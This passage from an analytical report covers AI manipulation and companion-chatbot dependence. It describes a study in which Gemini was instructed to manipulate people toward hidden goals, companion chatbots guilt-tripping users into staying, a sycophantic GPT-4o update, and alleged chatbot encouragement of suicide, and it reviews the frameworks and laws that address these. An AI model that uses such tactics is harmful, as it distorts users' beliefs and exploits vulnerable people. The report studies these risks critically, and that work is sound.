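Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro much more extensively, in nine studies with 10,101 participants. Each study covered one topic (public policy, finance or health) in one country (the UK, the US or India).

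Participants first rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the subject with Gemini for at least five exchanges, while others read flip cards. The researchers gave one version of Gemini a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. They gave a second version the same hidden goal without telling it to use those tactics, and instructed it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The cards were also one-sided, so the experiments compare a biased chatbot with biased reading material rather than with balanced advice.

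In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a local equivalent, between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then stake a bonus on their choice. In the health task, they compared two supplements, such as a sleep tablet that worked within 20 minutes but left some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects. They could then give up some or all of their bonus for a trial of the one they preferred. At the end, the researchers explained that the funds and supplements were fictitious.

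The table shows how many people moved towards the position the chatbot or the cards argued for. "Switched sides" covers people who began on the opposite side. "Grew more certain" covers people who began neutral or in agreement and moved at least half the remaining distance towards full agreement. The percentages come from the study's participant counts.

| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate | Odds ratio, manipulation against cards |
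|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 |
| | Grew more certain | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 |
| | Committed money | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 |
| Finance | Switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 |
| | Grew more certain | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 |
| | Committed money | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 |
| Health | Switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 |
| | Grew more certain | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 |
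| | Committed money | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 |

An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another. In the finance task, 316 people grew more certain after talking to the manipulative version and 328 did not, which gives odds of 0.96. Among those who read the cards, 99 grew more certain and 489 did not, which gives odds of 0.20. The odds ratio is 4.76. As shares of each group, these are 49% and 17%, so people who talked to the manipulative version were about three times as likely to grow more certain, not nearly five times.

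Gemini changed opinions far more than it changed what people did with their money. The effect on spending was clear only in finance. In health, the version with only a hidden goal was significantly worse than the cards at making people more certain.

King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the research, concludes that success in one domain does not predict success in another. Three domains are too few to establish a general rule, and some of the difference may come from the study's design. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, were more persuasive than the cards on finance or policy. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less helpful on health, perhaps because of its built-in caution about medical subjects. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22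 of 24 comparisons.

Despite these doubts, the practical advice to test a model in the settings where people will use it still holds. Akbulut and colleagues did not test companionship, romance or mental health, though they say all three may need study. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how well Gemini could manipulate someone who has confided in it for a year. Google DeepMind plans to study conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, as well as audio and video.

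### Trying and succeeding

Akbulut and colleagues use "efficacy" for how far a model changes beliefs or behaviour, and "propensity" for how often it uses manipulative cues. They checked the policy conversations for eight types of cue, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version of the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the version given only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views or actions on policy.

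Some cues may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it maligned some group or cast doubt on information from the people around them. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. Whether guilt works can also depend on its purpose. Guilt-inducing goodbyes from companion apps kept people chatting, but that is easier than changing their minds about a policy.

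Counting cues is difficult. The language model that counted them agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but matched human judgements on only 57% of a set of harder cases. Lay raters and experts also disagreed about what counted as manipulation, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large gap between the two versions.

In simulated conversations where the model was asked only to help someone make a decision, manipulative cues appeared in 1.9% of replies. This rate is low, and it is the closest of these figures to everyday use. If it held for personal conversations, which these studies did not measure, someone who receives 50 replies a day would still see about one cue daily.

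### What other frameworks cover

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion on a four-step scale from low to critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards. GPT-4o barely reached medium for persuasion in 2024.

OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. Under the revised framework, it tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of covert influence campaigns.

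Unlike a threshold, measures such as the ban on political campaigning apply however persuasive a model is. But OpenAI gave up its promise to hold back a model that became too persuasive.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, focuses on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. It has no threshold for manipulation, but Anthropic addresses manipulation through Claude's constitution and tests of model behaviour.

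The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each signatory must also decide in advance what level of risk it will accept.

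OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code. According to the GovAI review, both have published separate frameworks to meet their obligations under the Code and California's SB 53. A company's best-known safety policy can therefore omit manipulation even though the company has agreed to assess it elsewhere.

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. A foreign government's influence campaign clearly fits this definition. A company that deliberately trained a companion chatbot to keep millions of people talking might also fit. A chatbot that people come to need just because it is kind and always available would not, since nobody set out to distort their behaviour or beliefs. Signatories must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health,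 and an assessor could consider widespread dependence as one of these.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts and backed by some 30 countries, classifies manipulation as a malicious use of AI, alongside cyberattacks and weapons, and puts emotional reliance in a separate category. It finds that AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, but that documented use for manipulation in the real world is not yet widespread.

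The report discusses companion chatbots under risks to human autonomy. These apps have tens of millions of users, and the report notes that a small share of them show patterns of increased loneliness and reduced social contact. It describes the evidence on psychological effects as mixed. Treating companion chatbots separately from propaganda makes sense because the two call for different responses. Frontier frameworks have addressed propaganda but largely left out users' reliance on companion chatbots.

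### Dependence without a culprit

Google DeepMind's framework covers misuse, which it defines as "threat actors" using a model's capabilities to cause harm, and misalignment, by which it means models that might escape human control. Neither category would cover a retired man who talks to Gemini every night for a year and gradually stops seeing his brother. Nobody has misused Gemini in this case, and Gemini has not tried to convince him of anything or escaped human control.

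His loss is too small to be severe by itself. In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. These levels cover weapons and models that could evade oversight, but not manipulation, though Google DeepMind may add more.

The framework recommends against very costly security for manipulative models, partly because the harm would unfold slowly and society could defend itself. That is plausible for disinformation, which journalists and election officials can spot and answer, but they have nothing to answer when users become dependent. A user's brother may notice that the user has stopped calling, but he has no way of knowing that the same thing is happening in other families.

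Google DeepMind says its other safety practices deal with risks outside the framework, so this man's situation may still receive attention. But the company has not published a threshold for cases like his or promised what it would do if a model crossed one.

### Should the frameworks cover dependence?

Capability thresholds work best for risks that grow with a model's capabilities, and dependence doesn't follow that pattern. People confided in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Kirk and colleagues produced attachment with a 2024 model by changing its manner, and the most effusive version was less effective than a moderate one. A threshold low enough to catch dependence would probably have caught most chatbots already on the market. It would also miss much of what a company adds around the model, such as notifications and invented personas.

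Dependence is also hard to test for because it may take months to appear, whereas a developer can check in a few weeks whether a model helps people build weapons. A threshold that nobody can test before release soon becomes a formality. Safety teams have limited time, and a framework that covers every serious harm may leave too little attention for a possible pandemic.

Supporters of wider frameworks can argue that a public promise is most useful when it conflicts with a company's interests, so companies need one on dependence more than on fraud. Google has little to lose by stopping a fraudster from using Gemini, but a company that makes its chatbot less compelling may lose subscribers.

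If 0.15% of users showed heightened attachment on a service with a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people. Many of them might be unharmed. But even if every one of them had drifted away from a close friend, that loss would fall outside OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage.

An episode at OpenAI lends some support to each side. On 25 April 2025, ten days after it dropped persuasion from its framework, the company released an update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the update had done well in automated tests and small trials with users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy. It acknowledged that such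 behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block future launches.

No capability threshold would have stopped that update, because the model had not become more capable in any dangerous way, but a rule about the model's behaviour might have stopped it. Such a rule could be part of a frontier framework or separate from it, provided that the company published it in advance and had to report when a model broke it.

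Choosing the threshold would be the hard part. A useful rule would have to specify in advance whether a setback like the one from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's own test for emotional dependence should delay a release.

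## What laws forbid and require

A company can't rewrite a law as it can its own safety framework. But a regulator or court must be able to establish that someone broke the law, and it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a person to lose friends. Most laws so far therefore cover violations that are easier to prove, such as failing to check a user's age, failing to disclose that the chatbot is a machine, or producing a prohibited kind of sentence for a child. China has come closest to regulating dependence itself.

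### The European Union's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the first ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. A company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
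3. These techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition is broader than the word "purposefully" suggests. Under the guidelines, a system can qualify even if no human intended it to manipulate anyone, for example if it learned to do so from its training data or from human feedback. Nobody would have to prove that a company wanted its AI companion to plead jealously with users. The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, which could include guilt-tripping.

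Companies have a partial defence, because the Commission does not count incidental manipulation as purposeful if the company took appropriate steps against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. The guidelines give the example of a general-purpose chatbot, whose provider should build in safeguards before launch. A company is therefore in a better position if it has tested its characters for guilt trips.

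For the third condition, the Commission suggests drawing on EU consumer law, under which a practice can be unfair if it is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. In its 2021 guidance on that law, the Commission treated continuing to use a service as such a decision, so staying in a chat might qualify too.

The fourth condition excludes most everyday cases, because losing half an hour is not significant harm. The Commission also wants the bans read narrowly, since they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, and anyone affected can complain to one. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

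A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only where there is significant harm. Loneliness, grief and heartbreak are common reasons for turning to a companion chatbot, but they are not on the list. A widower could be covered only on another ground, such as old age or poverty.

### Disclosure, data protection and unfair design

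Since 2 August 2026, providers of chatbots in the EU have had to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The duty does not apply where this is already obvious. The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems that summer, but AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the delay does not cover this duty. Like Character.AI's notice to adults, this disclosure does little for dependent users who already know they are talking to an AI.

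Italy has used data-protection law against a companion app. In February 2023 its data-protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data, had given them inadequate information about that processing, and had no age checks at the time of the 2023 order, even though it said minors could not use the service.

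The authority could fine the company because it only had to show what was missing from the company's policies and sign-up process. It did not rule that Replika had made anyone dependent. The same approach would not work against a companion app with a lawful privacy notice and a sound age check, even if its characters acted emotionally needy.

The Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law against manipulative and addictive design, could fill part of this gap. The Commission planned to propose it in late 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so it will not bind anyone soon. How much it would help users of companion apps would depend on whether it bans particular features outright or again requires proof of serious harm.

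### State laws in America

New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the law defines an AI companion as a system that retains information from earlier interactions to personalise the relationship, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI at the start of a session and every three hours, and must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and directing users to crisis services. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

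California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a crisis protocol. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, and must take measures against sexually explicit material. The main difference is that injured people can sue the company themselves (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*), which could make mistakes expensive.

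Three-hour reminders can miss dependent users. Someone who cannot get to sleep without a half-hour chat would never see one.

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve state laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Several also bar chatbots from posing as mental health professionals.

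Ten of the twelve give minors extra protection, generally by requiring "reasonable measures" against sexual content, rewards that encourage more use, and emotional manipulation or dependence (for example, discouraging a child from seeking help from adults). Connecticut's stricter law forbids a company to offer minors a companion if the company could reasonably foresee that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions.

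Several states focused on minors because a White House order discouraging state AI laws made an exception for child safety, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). The commission found documented emotional and relational harms among adults as well as minors.

The commission also concluded that separating "AI companions" from other chatbots makes little sense for policy, because the risks come from the underlying technology and design. It acknowledged that there is little evidence of a causal link across the whole population, but argued that waiting for conclusive evidence had already failed with social media.

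One of the two bills that prompted the Virginia study would have required operators to identify users who were developing emotional dependence and reduce the risks to them. The commission's own policy options do not include that duty. They include break reminders every two hours and easy exits. By default, the chatbot would also have limited sycophancy and no emulated empathy or romance, but adults could turn these features on.

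### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York went much further when Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) on 28 October 2026. From 1 January 2027, the law bars operators from providing minors with twelve "unsafe AI companion features". The examples in the table are not part of the law.

| What the chatbot must not do | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions | "I was sad all day without you" |
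| State or imply a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure | "I'm your best friend" |
| Present output as its personal opinion or as an emotional appeal, even if asked | Naming its favourite band |
| Flatter the user or be sycophantic | Calling a weak essay brilliant |
| Raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response | Asking a child doing algebra whether they feel lonely |
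| Use health or personal information from over 12 hours ago or any earlier session | Mentioning last week's row with a parent |
| Deceive minors about being a machine that cannot feel | Claiming to be conscious |
| Simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general specifies | Depends on future regulations |
| Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse | Tips for hiding skipped meals |
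| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | "Don't tell your mum about us" |
| Put engagement above its safety guardrails | Continuing a dangerous role-play to keep the user chatting |
| Produce or facilitate sexually explicit material | Any such output |

The law covers any generative AI with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", so it applies to ChatGPT and Claude as well as Replika. Tools for customer service, research, technical help or improving efficiency are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics. Systems that a business uses internally are also exempt.

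The law defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, but an operator can't avoid the restrictions by not asking users their age. It may provide the twelve features only if it has also used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a covered minor. In practice, every New Yorker gets the restricted version until the operator has checked their age. The operator can accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult.

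The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, repayment of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The law does not require proof that a child was harmed or that the company meant to manipulate anyone.

New York's new law also reverses part of the state's earlier approach. The 2025 law used unprompted questions about emotions to help define a companion, while the new one treats them as unsafe for minors. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness and make young users feel guilty for leaving.

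The limit on memory may prevent companies from detecting dependence. To detect it, a company would have to compare what a teenager wrote on different days, but the law restricts features that use personal information from earlier sessions. It is unclear whether this restriction covers safety systems that run in the background.

### Federal regulators and the courts

The United States has no federal law on chatbots. By August 2026, the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and to give minors crisis resources and remind them to take a break after three hours.

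In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain what they had done to evaluate the safety of their chatbots as companions and to limit harm to children. The orders were part of an inquiry and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

In the best-known lawsuit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to a character that encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and that the app was defectively designed.

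In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product, at least for claims about its design, and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Character.AI and Google settled several suits over minors in January 2026 (New York State Senate, *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*). The Florida case was settled (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*), so no jury decided whether the app had contributed to the death of Garcia's son, or whether designing a chatbot to foster attachment makes it defective. Other families can cite the judge's ruling, but an early decision by one trial judge does not bind other courts.

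States have since brought their own cases. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 over allegedly addictive design. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. These suits rely on general consumer protection law, which covers adults too. JCOTS warns that attorneys general often lack the resources to pursue such cases.

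### China's rules on dependence

China's rules on "human-like interactive services" took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover AI that imitates a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction to the public. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they do not involve such interaction.

City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's full translation, includes three provisions that address dependence directly:

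- Providers must not pander to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships.
- Providers must not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.
- If a provider finds that a user tends towards excessive dependence or addiction, it must remind them, with a pop-up or something equally prominent, that the content comes from an AI.

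The rules are less clear about whether providers must look for dependence. According to Singer and Sheehan, the draft published in December 2025 instructed providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence. The final text drops that instruction but requires providers to be able to warn about over-dependence. They could hardly do this without some way of detecting it, so a weaker form of the duty seems to remain. The rules do not define excessive dependence or set an acceptable error rate for detecting it, although most detections could be false alarms if dependence is rare.

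The required response is also weak, because it is only another disclosure. All users must also get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, whether or not they show signs of dependence.

Other provisions are more practical. When a user asks to leave, by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and not prolong the interaction. It must also announce the closure of a service in advance, or promptly if that is impossible. Such a rule would have entitled Soulmate's users to notice, though they would still have lost their companions.

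Providers may not offer minors virtual partners, virtual relatives or similar intimate relationships. They need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. If any user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation, which critics feared could make matters worse.

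China's internet regulator and other government departments enforce the rules. Providers must submit a safety assessment when they launch such a service and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the fines at about $1,500 to $15,000 for serious violations or a refusal to correct problems, and up to about $30,000 for violations that harm someone's life or health. These fines are small for a large company, but officials can also order it to stop offering the service.

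*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), published in a Chinese law journal, criticises the rules for defining terms unclearly and identifying vulnerable people too crudely. It proposes taking users' mental state into account. This would help a depressed adult who is too old for the protections given to minors and too young for those given to the elderly, but it would also require companies to know more about their users' mental health.

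### "I'll be sad if you leave"

Suppose a user tells a companion character that he is going to bed, and it replies that it will be sad if he leaves. The table shows how three laws would probably apply if he is 15 and if he is 30, assuming the conversation takes place after New York's new law comes into force.

| Law | User aged 15 | User aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Legal unless significant harm is likely, though his age counts as a vulnerability | Legal unless significant harm is likely |
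| New York's S9051B | Illegal | Legal once the company has checked the user's age |
| China's rules | Illegal if it obstructs his exit, and the character must not be a virtual partner or relative | Illegal if it obstructs the user's exit |

In the EU, the reply is arguably manipulative and, if it implies real feelings, deceptive. The boy might also stay when he would otherwise have gone to sleep. But the case would probably still fail because the harm isn't significant enough. If this happened every night until he was missing school, a regulator would have a much better case under either ban. If he were 30, only the first ban would normally apply, and it would also require significant harm.

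New York's law forbids sending the boy this reply, even if he laughs and logs off, because the reply suggests a human emotion and makes an emotional appeal. The company might escape liability if he had passed a permitted age check with his older brother's help, since it would not actually know that he was a minor. The new law permits sending the reply to an adult only if the company has verified the adult's age.

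In China, the reply seems to violate the exit rule for a user of either age, if saying he is going to bed counts as asking to end the session. The general ban on inducing dependence would be harder to apply because it also refers to damage to the user's real relationships. The exit rule would not apply if the companion had made the remark mid-conversation, before the user tried to leave.

China's exit rule fits this case best because pleas to stay when a user tries to leave are a problem at any age. De Freitas and colleagues found that such pleas delay adults from leaving, and banning these pleas doesn't require knowing the user's age or measuring their dependence.

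### Objections and lawmakers' replies

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories in New York's law are broadly worded or undefined. She questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Her organisation cites a chatbot that tells a child it is proud of them for confiding something, which could be encouragement or illegal flattery. The law also applies "at any point" in an interaction, so a single sentence might violate it.

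New York's law allows, but does not require, the attorney general to clarify it through regulations. Companies must comply from January whether or not those regulations exist. The attorney general's office also helped write the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, generally requires reasonable measures against harmful behaviour, along with risk assessments and independent audits, according to Brinsa. It is no more precise about flattery than New York's law, but a company can show what it did to prevent flattery.

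Age checks affect adults as well as children. Someone who uses a chatbot to talk about an affair or a miscarriage may be unwilling to prove their age first. S9051B therefore requires companies to offer at least one method that does not rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies must delete the information collected for the check immediately afterward, unless another law requires them to keep it. These protections are useful but depend on companies and their contractors complying, and any method that estimates age will misjudge some people.

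The free-speech objection is more serious in the United States than in Europe or China. The First Amendment protects the right to receive speech as well as to speak, so users might challenge a law even if a chatbot has no rights. Virginia's commission recommends regulating design features instead of content. New York's lawmakers used the language of design too, but they defined most of the twelve features by what the chatbot produces, including "personal opinions". A court could easily treat that as a restriction on content. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks for websites, but that law covered pornography, not ordinary opinions such as a chatbot's view of a band.

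Critics also fear that children will lose useful help. The Business Council of New York State argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill would cover tutoring, language-learning and accessibility tools that pose none of the dangers of companion chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a child who tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The chatbot may be barred from using the earlier conversation to warn the child.

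The same limit could affect emotional support. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been cutting herself, it may not be allowed to use that on Tuesday when she writes that she had a bad day, though a good counsellor would remember it. New York's older law would still require a response if she expressed thoughts of self-harm again.

Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, replied that lawmakers had to act to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes him as saying that lawmakers could no longer tell parents they were "not taking the safety of their children seriously". Preventing such deaths is a strong reason to ban chatbots from encouraging suicide or secrecy, but a weaker reason to ban them from remembering an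 allergy. The attorney general can add features to the list but does not clearly have the power to remove them.

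## Whose psychological expertise the frameworks use

Legislators have mostly left companies to work out how to recognize dependence in a conversation, and companies have asked clinicians and researchers for help. These experts write sample replies, rate the model's answers and comment on drafts, but they have little formal power over what a company releases.

### OpenAI's clinicians and advisers

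OpenAI gets most of its clinical advice from its Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. In the months before its October 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI drew on more than 170 of them, all psychiatrists, psychologists or primary care practitioners. Each did at least one of four tasks:

- writing ideal replies to prompts about mental health
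- analysing the model's replies from a clinical point of view
- rating the safety of replies from different models
- giving general advice on OpenAI's approach

Clinicians probably have the most influence when they write ideal replies, because those replies show OpenAI what to teach the model. OpenAI hasn't published how many clinicians did each task. It says it defines a problem and begins to measure it before outside experts review its definitions. A psychologist who thought OpenAI was looking for the wrong signs of dependence could therefore object only after the company had drafted its definition.

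The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which OpenAI announced in October 2025, has a broader role. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says that members will advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, but that OpenAI remains responsible for its decisions. The company had already consulted some of them about parental controls, including how to word a message telling parents that their child may be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that the council and the physician network worked on a feature that lets adults choose someone to notify if they may need support.

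The council began with eight members, and OpenAI's page now lists six. Their fields include young people's use of social media, child development and digital treatments for depression. None of the original eight was a suicide prevention expert, as *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* noted.

A dispute over erotic content tested the council's influence. In the month the council started work, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The council's members reportedly warned unanimously that AI-generated erotica could make users unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to use the mode. OpenAI continued with the plan despite the warning, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned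 against erotic mode* reports that the company's age detection had mistaken about 12% of minors for adults.

OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely in March 2026, after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The council had not been able to stop the project by itself. It may have contributed to the decision, but so may the investors, who have other ways to influence a company.

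The American Psychological Association (APA), which represents more than 173,000 psychologists, students and affiliates, also reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's rules for teenagers before the company published them in December 2025. OpenAI said the APA "offered important insights for the long term", but did not publish the APA's comments or say whether it changed the draft in response. The APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, contributed a statement calling for more protection for younger users and close supervision by trusted adults, but did not endorse the rules.

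OpenAI and the American Psychological Association (APA) began working together more closely in August 2026. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) describes plans for joint guides for parents, and for resources to help clinicians and school psychologists recognise overreliance. These could help people who notice a teenager withdrawing, but the plans do not give the APA a say in whether OpenAI releases a model.

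### Advisers at other companies

A team of unnamed in-house experts helps Anthropic decide how Claude should behave in sensitive conversations. Anthropic names three outside organizations. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis helplines, supplies the contacts that Claude's website shows to users who may be at risk. The International Association for Suicide Prevention is gathering advice from clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts. Anthropic has also joined the Family Online Safety Institute, which promotes children's safety online. Anthropic does not mention asking any of the three about emotional dependence.

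Google and Character.AI have also named child-safety organisations. When Google opened Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to teenagers in 2023, it credited the Family Online Safety Institute with advice. Character.AI said in December 2024 that it had worked with the non-profit ConnectSafely on safety for teenagers. Such groups know a good deal about children online, but their field does not cover adults who are losing touch with their friends.

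### What the clinicians' ratings show

Psychiatrists and psychologists judged that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance (n=507). The reductions were 39% for severe mental health symptoms such as psychosis (n=677) and 52% for self-harm and suicide (n=630). The sample sizes probably count responses rather than clinicians, since they add up to 1,814 and OpenAI says the experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses.

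OpenAI reported a 42% reduction from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in replies that clinicians disliked, but did not give the underlying rates. If clinicians disliked half of GPT-4o's replies, they disliked 29% of GPT-5's. If they disliked 10% of GPT-4o's, the new rate was about 6%. Assuming each model wrote about half of the 507 replies, the first drop would be far too big to attribute to chance, but the second could be due to chance. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, which makes a high starting rate more plausible.

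OpenAI calls the raters independent, but they belonged to the same network that wrote ideal replies. OpenAI does not say in its announcement whether any clinician both wrote ideal replies and rated the models' replies, or whether raters knew which model had written a reply. A psychologist who helped write the ideal replies might well prefer a model that had learned from them.

The raters also disagreed fairly often. Across the three areas, they reached the same verdict on 71% to 77% of replies, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. Raw agreement is a flattering measure, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

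κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of replies on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

If two clinicians each called half of the replies undesirable at random, they would agree that a quarter were undesirable and another quarter desirable, so *p*ₑ would be 0.5. If each called 80% undesirable, *p*ₑ would be 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. The table shows what OpenAI's percentages would mean under these assumptions.

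| Replies each rater calls undesirable | Agreement by chance | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed a scale on which kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 as fair, and 0 to 0.20 as slight. Agreement among OpenAI's clinicians could fall into any of these bands, since the company published neither kappa nor the share of replies they disliked. A low kappa would not prove that the clinicians were careless, because raters have few chances to agree on a good reply when nearly all the replies are bad.

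Regardless of the kappa value, two clinicians gave opposite verdicts on roughly one reply in four. It would help to know what they disagreed about. For example, one clinician might want the model to suggest phoning a friend, while another might think a person who has just admitted to being lonely needs to be heard first.

### Theories behind the definitions

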